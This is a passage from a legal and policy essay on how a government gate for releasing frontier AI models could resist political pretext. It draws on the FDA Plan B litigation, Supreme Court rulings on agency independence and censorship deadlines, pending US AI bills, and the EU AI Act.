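The closest precedent for political interference in a product gate is the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) handling of Plan B, an emergency contraceptive pill that works best within 24 hours of sex. The FDA approved it for sale by prescription in 1999, and in April 2003 its manufacturer applied to sell it without one. That December the agency's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favor, and its own scientists agreed. On May 6, 2004, Steven Galson, the acting director of the FDA's drug center, rejected the application, saying there was too little evidence about girls under 16.

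Women's health groups and individual women sued in 2005, and their lawyers questioned FDA officials under oath. One official testified that Galson's superior had called a refusal the only way "to appease the [present] administration's constituents". Another said Galson doubted he could keep his job if he disagreed. In 2009, Judge Korman concluded in *Tummino v. Torti* that the FDA had not acted in good faith.

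His evidence came largely from comparing the agency's handling of Plan B with its usual practice. The Government Accountability Office's *Food and Drug Administration* (2005) had already done much of that comparison, which looked at the refusal alongside 67 other decisions on switching a drug from prescription to over-the-counter sale.

| Step | Usual practice | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the decision | The directors of the offices that reviewed the drug sign | They disagreed and didn't sign, so the acting head of the drug center did |
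| Outside advice | The FDA followed its advisers on every other such application in a decade | It rejected their recommendation |
| Choosing the advisers | Scientists propose names and the commissioner's office clears them | The commissioner's office sent names down, many of them anti-abortion activists, according to one official |
| Timing | Officials decide after the scientific reviews | Staff heard the answer in January 2004, and reviews continued until April |
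| Method | Reviewers apply results from older teenagers to younger ones | Galson refused to |
| White House | It takes no part in such decisions | The commissioner briefed its staff |

The FDA had a fair reply to some of this. It told GAO that senior managers naturally get involved in controversial decisions, and it told the court that every drug is different. The first point is even stronger for AI, since every frontier model is high-profile and a minister will always take an interest. The change of method is better evidence of pretext, and so is the timing, because an official who knows the answer before the tests are finished isn't relying on them.

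GAO also found that the FDA had followed its general procedures, so checking whether officials completed each required step would have revealed little wrong. Comparing the decision with the agency's usual practice worked only because the agency had a long history. An AI ministry making its first decision will have no usual practice to compare it with, so the gate law has to specify from the start who signs and who picks the outside experts.

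The sworn testimony also mattered, because a judge can look beyond the administrative record when there is a strong showing of bad faith. Korman then asked whether political pressure had caused the agency to act on factors that the drug law made irrelevant. The government never rebutted the evidence that pressure had done so, and relied instead on a privilege that keeps internal deliberations secret.

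The FDA had meanwhile allowed women 18 and older to buy the drug without a prescription, just as the Senate was considering the nominee for FDA commissioner. FDA officials thought 17-year-olds could use the drug safely, but the commissioner said pharmacists would find an age limit of 17 too hard to enforce. Korman said this reason "lacks all credibility" and ordered the FDA to include 17-year-olds within 30 days. He sent the question of younger girls back to the agency because it had new leaders, chosen by a new president, and he thought scientists should decide.

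### The override in the open

The agency took almost three years to answer. Its scientists and its new commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, concluded that a one-pill version was safe for all ages. In December 2011, President Obama's health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered Hamburg to refuse the request anyway. The president, facing re-election, endorsed the decision the next day.

This time the override was a signed memo, and in *Tummino v. Hamburg* Judge Korman went through its reasons sentence by sentence. Sebelius said the manufacturer had no data on the youngest girls, but Korman pointed out that the FDA had told the manufacturer it didn't need to supply them. She cited differences in maturity between younger and older girls. He answered that these affect decisions about sex, whereas the legal question was whether a buyer could follow the label. She objected that 11-year-olds could buy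 the pill, but named no harm it would do them, and fewer than 200,000 girls of that age in the country could become pregnant. She also did not explain why girls of 13 to 16 should be refused.

In April 2013 he struck down all the remaining restrictions, as FDA Law Blog's *Federal Court Orders FDA to Approve OTC Emergency Contraception Without Restrictions* (2013) reported. The government appealed but dropped the appeal that June.

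The Bush administration hid its override behind Galson's signature, and exposing it took four years and many depositions. Sebelius put hers in writing under her own name, and the judge rejected it in about sixteen months, relying on little more than her memo. He also thought the political motive was obvious, but said her reasons failed even without it. A gate law probably can't stop a minister from overruling the testers, but it can require the minister to do so in a signed document that answers their findings.

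The litigation still took eight years from first lawsuit to final ruling, by which time any AI model would be obsolete. RAPS's *Judge Demolishes FDA's Plan B Appeal* also quotes the judge's later admission that he had no authority to review the refusal of the manufacturer's own application. He could act only because 66 health organizations had filed a separate petition in 2001 asking for the same thing. An AI gate would do well to let outsiders petition too. That would also help if the minister cleared Birch's model against the testers' advice, since Birch would never sue but a hospital association might.

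### Can Congress still make a regulator independent?

The United States has traditionally kept presidents out of such decisions by assigning them to a bipartisan commission whose members the president could fire only for misconduct or neglect. That protection is mostly gone. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling a 1935 decision. Trump had fired the commission's two Democrats in 2025 because they didn't fit his priorities.

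The majority reasoned that officials who enforce the law use the president's power and must answer to the president, who answers to voters. This is a serious argument for AI too, because voters should know whom to blame if a ministry clears a model that helps somebody kill thousands of people. The majority added that supposedly independent agencies often end up serving Congress instead.

In a separate 5–4 ruling the same day, the justices upheld the limits on firing governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). But the safety regulators that an AI gate would resemble are much more exposed to removal. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) lists the Consumer Product Safety Commission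 among the agencies now in doubt, and critics quoted in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) expect the ruling against removal protections to reach the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A commission that blocks AI models would clearly be enforcing the law, so statutory independence almost certainly wouldn't protect it.

A commission would still have some advantages over a cabinet secretary. Several people have to vote, a member who disagrees can publish a dissent, and a member with a conflict of interest can step aside while the others decide. However, a president can now fire a member who dissents.

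The ruling may leave room for an independent body that only tests. The majority noted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case in which the justices let a commission with members chosen by Congress investigate and report but not enforce. Congress could perhaps protect the head of a testing agency from being fired at will if the agency only measured models and reported the scores. If the agency's findings bound the minister, it would probably be exercising executive power, and the president could fire its head.

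An independent tester whose findings the minister can overrule looks better than one whose findings are binding. If the findings are binding, the pressure shifts from the minister to the tester, where outsiders are less likely to notice it. With an independent tester, the minister can overrule a finding only by contradicting it in writing. That is how Kathleen Sebelius lost in court after she overruled the FDA on emergency contraception. The duty to overrule in writing should apply equally to clearing a model that failed and blocking one that passed.

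Funding matters as much as job protection, because an administration that dislikes the testers' findings could leave them without enough money to finish a test instead of firing them. CAISI has a budget of $15 million. Sexton wants at least $100 million, which the America First Policy Institute also supports.

### Testers that cannot block

Under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but couldn't block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan (2026) observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that such a gate constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff to keep up. CAISI would also develop its test methods with the companies whose models it tests. This design would leave a hostile official almost no power to misuse, but it would also give the public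 little protection from a dangerous model.

The FRONTIER Act would give much of the checking to private auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations. The government would license them and the developers would pay them. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary would decide what to do. Sexton argues that auditors may become rubber stamps for the companies that pay them, and that they will have more trouble than a government agency in getting classified information.

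A third problem concerns pretext. Because the government licenses the auditors, a minister could threaten the license of any auditor that kept finding Alder's models safe. The licensing power should instead sit with somebody who has no say over individual models. Paying auditors from a common pool funded by all developers, and assigning them by lot, would at least partly address the rubber-stamp problem, since Alder couldn't choose a friendly auditor.

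Khan suggests that with only about five frontier developers to test, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. That seems right as long as somebody outside the ministry repeats a sample of the tests.

### The European version

The European Union's AI Act splits the work differently. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the EU's AI Office that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. Article 91 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model, bring in outside experts and demand access, including to source code. Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing its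 rules for these models.

The panel improves on the American arrangement because its experts must be independent of the developers and can issue alerts without a politician's permission. But it can't veto anything, and the Commission can act without an alert. The AI Office is also part of the Commission, so the same institution evaluates models and decides what to do about them, and it also has the job of promoting European AI companies. Since most frontier developers are American, people would naturally suspect the Commission of favoring European companies.

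The wording of Article 93 is also a little worrying. The Commission can order safeguards only after an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. Restricting or recalling a model is a harsher step, but the article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". The protections come from outside the article: the Commission formally acts as a body of 27 members, which limits the effect of one member's grudge, and the EU's Court of Justice can review its actions.

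### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a mixture of these arrangements. In June, before the letter, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked developers to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports, while Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, goes further and calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the labs, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor.

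Evaluators inside the labs would make it harder for the minister to invent a danger, because someone else would have watched the model's development. But they would also learn a great deal about Alder that Birch would like to know, and they might grow too friendly with the labs' staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants and limits how long each one stays, which is a sensible rule to borrow.

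The power over training is the part of the proposal most open to pretextual use. A model can't be tested before it exists, so the ministry would be acting on a forecast, and outsiders would have no test to rerun. If Congress grants this power, its use should rest on facts that somebody can check, such as the measured abilities of the developer's previous model or the state of the developer's security.

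Opposition comes from several directions. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to the September essay, agrees that competition pushes companies to lower their standards, but doubts that the company currently winning the race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, should design the rules. That doubt is a better reason to examine the details closely than to reject outside testing, which would bind Anthropic too.

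The politics will probably matter more than the arguments. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members to want heavy regulation but notes that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. A president who in June won the power to fire commissioners is unlikely to sign a law that takes AI decisions away from him.

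### Recusal and contact logs

Some officials should stay out of particular cases, whoever decides. The federal conflict-of-interest statute bars officials from matters that affect their own finances, but it exempts the president and doesn't cover grudges. Courts have gone somewhat further for formal hearings. In 1970 the D.C. Circuit threw out a Federal Trade Commission ruling against a chain of charm schools because the chairman had given a speech that seemed to prejudge the case, and it ordered the commission to reconsider without him.

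A gate law could apply that test to every blocking order and exclude officials who are negotiating with the developer, as Michael was with Anthropic, or suing it. The rule works poorly when a single secretary decides, because the deputy who steps in still reports to the secretary. A better substitute is an official from another department whom the law names in advance.

Contact logs would put meetings like the lunch in the first section on record. Every official who discusses a pending decision with a developer, a rival or the White House would record the date, the people and what each side asked for, and the log would go into the administrative record. In the Plan B case, the FDA commissioner discussed the drug with a White House aide on the day the manufacturer applied. The public learned this only through the lawsuit.

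The duty to keep a log has to cover every federal official who takes part in the decision, not just those in one ministry. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly took his warning about Fable 5 to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Commerce Department then sent the letter, while White House officials told reporters that the models could return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department's own file might contain none of those conversations. To avoid discouraging warnings like Amazon's, which may have been entirely justified, the law could let officials withhold a source's name from the developer and show it to the judge. Some meetings will still go unlogged, but an unlogged meeting that later came to light would itself be evidence.

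Neither tool helps if the whole government has a conflict of interest. Lau and colleagues report that in June, while officials were restricting both companies' models, OpenAI's chief executive was at the White House to discuss giving the government a stake in OpenAI. Nobody has agreed on terms, and Trump spoke of similar arrangements with other AI companies. But if the government owned part of Birch and none of Alder, every official deciding on Alder's model would work for a shareholder in Alder's competitor.

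## Time limits, burden of proof and court review

If every official in the government has a reason to favor Birch, Alder needs to get its case before a judge while its model is still worth selling. Two bills before Congress handle this very differently.

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act is close to becoming law. House members introduced both on July 23, 2026. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was pressing for a September committee session on it (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

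Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on December 4 that Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. It also describes two rivals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release, and a draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Bills that haven't passed expire when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act is still worth following day by day because it sets a deadline for almost every step.

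### An emergency order, day by day

Suppose the July text is law and the Secretary of Commerce wants to stop Alder's new model. The Secretary must first warn Alder and give it a chance to respond and to fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary can skip the warning but must explain why in writing. The U.S. House of Representatives text then produces this schedule:

| Day | Step |
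|---|---|
| 0 | Alder receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for Alder to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide, if Alder asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it |

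Delay works against the Secretary, who can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force and only after deciding any hearing Alder has asked for. If the Secretary hasn't issued a final order by day 45, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. Alder can shorten the wait by asking for a hearing. If it asks on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and the provisional order lapses a week after the decision.

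At the hearing the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The drafters didn't define the phrase. In federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a much lower standard than showing that something is probably true.

The Secretary must lift an order once Alder meets the conditions written into it or the danger passes, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it. Unless the order says otherwise, it covers every modified version of the model and any later model trained largely on the blocked one. That stops Alder from evading the order with a trivial change, but if Alder retrains the model to remove the danger, the repaired version stays off the market until the Secretary agrees that the repair worked.

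The biggest gap is in the first 45 days. Courts have to wait for a final order, so a Secretary who lets the provisional one lapse never has to defend it to a judge. The Secretary could then do the same to Alder's next model, since a new model presents new facts. Alder can't ignore the order and wait to defend itself, because each violation costs up to $10 million a day and a willful one can bring ten years in prison.

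The exception for constitutional claims is narrow. It covers a claim that the emergency section, or the Secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish Alder for criticizing the government seems to fall outside it. Anthropic made that kind of claim against the Pentagon and won a temporary suspension 17 days after it sued. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that judges should not read a law as barring constitutional claims unless Congress has made that intent very clear, so Alder might still get a hearing. But it would spend some of its 45 days arguing over whether it was entitled to one.

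Once there is a final order, the federal district court in Washington must set a schedule within ten days of the lawsuit. Both it and the D.C. Circuit must move as fast as they can, but neither has a deadline for ruling. Anthropic's two lawsuits over the Pentagon's actions took 171 and 200 days to reach a final decision. At that speed, a Secretary would have renewed a 90-day order once or twice before the decision.

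### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Lieu cites the June shutdown of Anthropic's models to argue that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure", but his bill contains little procedure. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, which stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The order has no end date. The bill sets no burden of proof or standard of review, and it gives the company no right to see the evidence.

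The bill would still protect Alder better than the FRONTIER Act in two ways, though. Alder would have up to 60 days to go to the D.C. Circuit and could do so on the first day. The order must also be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and the options range from suspending a single account to shutting the system down. A judge could therefore ask why the Secretary shut down the whole system over one customer's account. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must describe any fix that would remove the danger but can block the model whether or not a fix exists.

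A law could easily combine the two. An order would lapse on a fixed date unless officials justified it, as in the FRONTIER Act, and the company could immediately go to court to argue that a milder step would be enough.

### The film censor's deadline

The best-known American rules on how long officials can hold something back come from film censorship. Ronald Freedman, who managed a theater in Baltimore, showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state convicted him, though it conceded that the censors would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Maryland's procedure did not guarantee a prompt ruling from a judge, and in the only reported appeal, a distributor had waited four months for a first ruling and six for a final one.

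The justices allowed film censorship to continue, but only under strict conditions:

- The censor has to approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed period.
- Until a judge rules, the censor can only preserve the existing situation, for as short a time as a sound decision allows.
- A judge must rule promptly, and the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.

The first condition would change a deployment gate most. Under both bills, a developer has to sue to challenge an order, whereas *Freedman* requires the government to go to court. If the developer gives in quietly, no judge sees the order. If orders lapsed unless the ministry filed a case within 14 days, any order kept in force past that deadline would go before a judge, even if the company was too frightened to sue. The Supreme Court set the same filing limit in 1971, when it read limits of 14 days to file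 and 60 days to get a ruling into a customs law on obscene imports.

The second condition treats models on sale differently from unreleased ones. Holding back an unreleased model preserves the existing situation. The June letter changed the existing situation because Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier.

These rules carry a risk that film censorship did not. If a busy judge misses the deadline and the order lapses, Alder might publish the weights of a dangerous model that afternoon, and nobody could recall them. A gate law should let the judge extend the order by a week or two at a time, giving reasons each time, so that it doesn't lapse just because the court is busy.

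*Freedman* binds the government only when it restricts speech because of its content, and it is unsettled whether that covers model weights. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to apply the same conditions to park event permits because officials weren't judging what anyone said. One Lawfare article argues similarly that a limit on dangerous models concerns what the weights do, not what they express. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even on source code, which is far more expressive. Another Lawfare article warns lawmakers to be precise about which part of an AI system they regulate, or see their laws "dashed against" American free speech protections.

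The nearest precedent is an unresolved case from the 1990s. The government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an export license to publish an encryption program. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in 1999, partly because export officials had almost unlimited discretion and no court could review their decisions. The court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing.

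Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This seems right. If weights are speech, a court may strike down a licensing system that lacks those protections in the first lawsuit. If they aren't, courts won't impose the protections, so developers will have them only if Congress writes them into the law. Officials who only want to stop dangerous models would lose little, since they would eventually have to prove their case to someone.

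However, the proposal needs to protect more than the release of weights, because most of the AI products a minister might want to block run on their developers' own servers.

### Evidence the developer can't see

Some of the evidence against a model will be secret. Suppose the ministry has an intelligence report that a criminal gang plans to use Alder's model against hospitals. Alder can't answer a report it hasn't read, and the ministry may have a good reason not to show it, such as protecting a spy in the gang.

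In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had denied Ralls due process. Before taking the company's property, officials had to tell it what they were doing, show it the unclassified evidence they relied on, and let it reply. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought the rights to build wind farms in Oregon near a Navy training area. The committee (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases, objected, and in September 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Officials gave Ralls none of the evidence. Judge Henderson, who dissented in Anthropic's case this year, wrote the opinion.

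Under the ruling, Alder would get the test scores and the ministry's reasoning, but not the report. Ralls still could not try to show in court that the wind farms were harmless, because the law bars courts from reviewing the president's finding of a threat. Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

A judge can have officials write an unclassified summary of classified evidence. In a 2012 case about an Islamic charity whose assets the Treasury Department had frozen, the Ninth Circuit held that officials should have considered writing a summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. The court still let the freeze stand because it thought a better procedure would not have changed the result. A summary's reliability also depends on the honesty of the official who writes it, since "credible reporting indicates criminal interest in the model" could describe a recorded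 phone call or a rumor.

A cleared lawyer can read the report and notice, for example, that its source has been wrong before. But Alder's lawyer can't ask Alder's engineers whether the attack in the report would work without revealing what is in it. Britain uses cleared lawyers called special advocates in some security cases, and once they have seen the secret material, they normally can't discuss the case with the person they represent. The government also decides who gets a clearance. In 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances at several law firms that had represented or employed his opponents. A gate law should name a pool of cleared lawyers and engineers in advance and bar the ministry from removing any of them during a case without a judge's permission.

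Finally, the judge can read the report in private. Judges do this often, and it would catch an official who cites a report that doesn't exist. It is a poor way to find errors in a real report, because the only people present who understand the subject work for the ministry.

As written, the FRONTIER Act goes further than *Ralls*, because the Secretary's duty to hand over the evidence at the hearing has no exception for secrets. But officials would probably refuse to give classified papers to people without clearances, or decide that they hadn't relied on the report after all. If they withhold a report from Alder's cleared lawyer, the law should bar them from using it to support the order.

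Secrecy is less of a problem for Alder than it was for Ralls, because Alder owns the model and can measure what it does, even if Alder never learns who wants to use it. A ministry that can prove the capability will seldom need the report.

### How closely the judge looks

An example order under the sample hacking rule helps compare the standards of review. The rule sets the limit at an average of five networks over five runs. Alder's model scores 4, 4, 4, 8 and 8, an average of 5.6, and the ministry blocks it as a threat to hospitals. In the two runs that scored 8, the testers gave the model a hacking tool that the published method doesn't mention. One tester objected by email, and the chief tester replied that real attackers would have the tool.

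Under a plausibility test, like the one WTO panels apply to security measures, the judge upholds the order because a model that breaks into networks could conceivably threaten a hospital. The judge requires nothing more, so the order would have stood even if nobody had tested the model.

Under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, which the FRONTIER Act uses for final orders, the judge reads the file and looks for an explanation. If the order didn't address the tester's email, or didn't explain why the ministry had departed from its own method, Alder should win. If it contained one good paragraph explaining why attackers would have the tool, Alder would probably lose. A minister with a grudge could therefore get an order through review by having someone write a careful explanation.

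Congress would gain little by switching to the substantial evidence standard, although it sounds tougher. Under that standard, the judge asks whether the whole file, including the email, contains enough evidence that a reasonable person could accept the ministry's conclusion. The Supreme Court said in 2019 that this threshold "is not high", and two scores of eight would very likely meet it. Antonin Scalia, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote in 1984 that the two standards are the same on questions of fact.

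With fresh review, the judge decides the question herself. She can have an outside tester run the model five more times by the published method, and if the average is 4, she strikes down the order. This is the only one of the four approaches in which the judge determines whether the model was over the limit.

Judges should not decide the rest of the case afresh, because they have no special ability to estimate how likely a criminal is to get past Alder's filters or how many patients would die, and another judge might reach a different answer. It seems best to split the order. Judges should decide afresh what the model scored and whether the testers followed the method, and leave reasoned forecasts about the consequences to the ministry. Officials would then try to present measurements as forecasts, for example by predicting that the model would exceed the limit with next year's tools. The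 law can prevent this by requiring a measured score over the limit before any forecast counts.

It would be reckless to make the ministry prove that a model will probably cause a catastrophe, because a 10% chance of thousands of deaths is reason enough to hold the model back. But a law can let officials act on a 10% chance and still make them prove the facts behind that estimate. So if the new runs are inconclusive, Alder should win the dispute over the score.

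### What a developer gets for winning

A judge ordinarily remedies a flawed order by vacating, or cancelling, it, and the agency can usually make the same decision again with better reasons. The FRONTIER Act largely closes off that route, perhaps by accident. A final order needs a provisional order in force, and the Secretary can't issue a second provisional order without materially different facts. So if a judge vacates an order on a truly dangerous model because the explanation was poor, the Secretary can't just reissue it with a better explanation. American courts sometimes leave a flawed decision in place while the agency repairs it, and a gate law should allow this once, for perhaps two weeks.

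For a product that goes out of date in months, a temporary suspension of the government's order matters more than the final ruling. Judges normally grant one if the company will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair later, but they also weigh the harm to everyone else. Anthropic's request to the D.C. Circuit failed on that last point in April. The FRONTIER Act is stricter and lets a court "suspend" or "stay" a final order only if it determines that the order is unlawful. Read literally, the Act would require Alder to win its case before it could get temporary relief.

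Legal costs are Alder's smallest concern. The Equal Access to Justice Act makes the government pay the winning party's legal fees when the government's position was not substantially justified, but it excludes companies worth more than $7 million or with more than 500 employees, which rules out nearly everyone who can train a frontier model.

Neither bill would repay lost sales, which are the real cost. The general law on suing agencies lets courts cancel decisions but not award damages. Alder couldn't collect from the official either, because in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to allow damages suits against federal officers for retaliating against speech. The constitutional right to compensation for property the government takes wouldn't help much, because in 2002 the Court held that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe didn't automatically count as a taking.

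European law allows damages, but they are hard to get. In January 2013 the European Commission blocked UPS from buying a rival parcel company, TNT. The EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2017 because the Commission had relied on a version of its economic model that it never showed UPS. FedEx had bought TNT by then. UPS claimed about €1.7 billion, and in 2022 the same court rejected the claim, finding that the Commission's error had not caused the loss.

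The main objection to compensation is that it would scare officials away from orders they ought to issue. Wrongly blocking Alder for 45 days might cost the public $640 million, but the government would pay no damages for wrongly failing to act, even if people died. A sensible official who had to decide quickly on an uncertain test result would therefore wait, which could be a much worse mistake than issuing an unnecessary order.

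Congress could compensate a developer only when a court finds that officials had no real evidence, or that they would have treated another company differently. The objection is right about a rule that paid for every mistaken order, but under this narrower rule an honest official with a disputed test would have nothing to fear. A cap on compensation would also help. The FRONTIER Act fines a developer up to $10 million a day for defying an order, and paying a wronged developer at that maximum rate would come to $450 million over 45 days.

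Even generous court awards would only modestly deter a minister with a grudge, because the Judgment Fund, a standing federal account, pays most awards against the government, not the ministry. Charging the ministry would deter more strongly, but it would also take money from the testers.

Officials will respond to the details of a payment rule. If Alder could claim payment only when the ministry dropped an order, officials would have a reason to keep a bad order in force. The payment should instead cover each day the order lasted and stop on the day the ministry admits the mistake.

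## What the government must publish

Alder can challenge a bad reason in court only if the ministry has committed itself to one. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge an agency's order by the reasons the agency gave at the time, not by better ones its lawyers find later. In 2020 the Court applied this rule against the first Trump administration, which had ended a program for immigrants brought to the country as children. It refused to consider new reasons that a homeland security secretary gave nine months after the decision.

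The rule doesn't help when judges will accept any conceivable reason, as they did for the Turkish steel tariff. A law creating a deployment gate should therefore make the ministry publish its reasons for each order and bar it from defending the order on any others.

Publication also lets outsiders compare cases. Once the ministry announces that it blocked Alder's model because it broke into seven networks, a security researcher can buy access to Birch's model and run a similar test on it.

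### The report on imported cars

Section 232 has long required officials to publish their security findings, but the requirement proved weak. In May 2018 the Commerce Department began investigating whether imported cars threatened national security. Secretary Ross sent Trump his report on February 17, 2019, but the law set no deadline for publishing it.

That May, Trump agreed that the imports were a threat. He imposed no tariffs and told his trade representative to negotiate with the European Union, Japan and others. His proclamation quoted the report five times, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2021). But the department kept the report secret. The Cause of Action Institute, a conservative legal group, had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for government records, and had sued to get it.

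In December 2019 Congress ordered the department to publish the report within 30 days. Two days before the deadline, the Justice Department's *Publication of a Report to the President* (2020) concluded that Trump could withhold it anyway. Its lawyers relied on executive privilege, a president's right to keep advice confidential, and on the risk to the trade talks. They acknowledged that the report contained no classified information.

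The worry about the talks was partly justified, since a report like this could show foreign governments what the president's advisers would settle for. But Trump was also using the finding as a threat against European negotiators, who couldn't read it. Four days after the opinion, he told reporters that tariffs on European cars were still possible, according to Roll Call's *White House angers GOP senator with executive privilege claim* (2020).

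Judge Carl Nichols read the report in private and, on January 14, 2021, let the department withhold all of it. He accepted that the privilege covered it as a confidential communication to the president, and this kind of privilege protects whole documents. The Biden administration posted the report online on July 6, 2021, after a statute, an act of Congress and a lawsuit had all failed to get it published under the previous president. The Department of Commerce (2021) printed it in the Federal Register that November.

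The published text showed Ross's reasoning. According to the National Taxpayers Union, which opposes most tariffs, he had found that imports were displacing cars made by "American-owned firms", and that this weakened the economy and so might impair national security. Carscoops, a car news site, noticed that he counted only General Motors, Ford and Tesla as American-owned. He excluded Chrysler, which had factories in Michigan but a parent company registered in the Netherlands.

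Ross's answer was that the military depends on technology that American-owned carmakers develop. That claim is arguable, and engineers could have debated it in 2019 if he had published the report. Pat Toomey, the Republican senator who drafted the order to publish it, said its authors had been "too embarrassed to let it see the light of day". The Cato Institute found vague language and little evidence in it. Both already opposed the tariffs, but once the report was published they knew what the argument was.

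In March 2025, back in office, Trump cited the 2019 finding when he imposed a 25% tariff on imported cars. Anyone could read the finding's reasoning by then, but judges don't review whether such a finding is right.

A gate law can avoid the two weaknesses that kept the report secret. It can make an order lapse if the ministry hasn't published its reasons within seven days. It can also give the decision to an agency head and require the order to state the reasons. The claim of privilege depended on the report being advice to a president, whereas the text of an order is the decision itself.

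### The suit over the secret framework

The framework for reviewing AI models, which officials completed around August 1 but have not published, has led to a similar dispute. On August 7 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often opposes the Trump administration in court, sent requests to four agencies. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws.

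Protect Democracy sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks only for the procedures around the classified tests and thresholds, not for the tests and thresholds themselves. The group quoted an unnamed White House official who, when asked about the framework, said that things may be unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". It wanted a fast answer because each new model goes through the process, and the information would be out of date within weeks.

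Some of the administration's usual allies agree with the group about publication. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right had asked for the framework's text. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally opposes AI regulation, accepted that officials might have to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

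Protect Democracy narrowed its request in September. On October 30 the government refused all of it, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and would not release even part of one:

- It withheld the framework, seven pages dated July 31, as a national security secret, as information protected by a 2015 law on sharing cyberthreats, and as internal deliberation.
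- It withheld 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access, partly because officials had drawn the names from confidential customer lists.
- For the legal authority, it pointed to a draft of the June executive order, which it withheld as internal and legal advice.

The second refusal is the easiest to defend, because a company's customer list is a normal business secret. The first is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, although officials may have classified the text since, or the remark may have been wrong. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that officials showed companies the final version without letting anyone scan or photograph it. But they had earlier sent those companies a draft and received edits, so it is hard to believe that all seven pages are too sensitive for everyone else.

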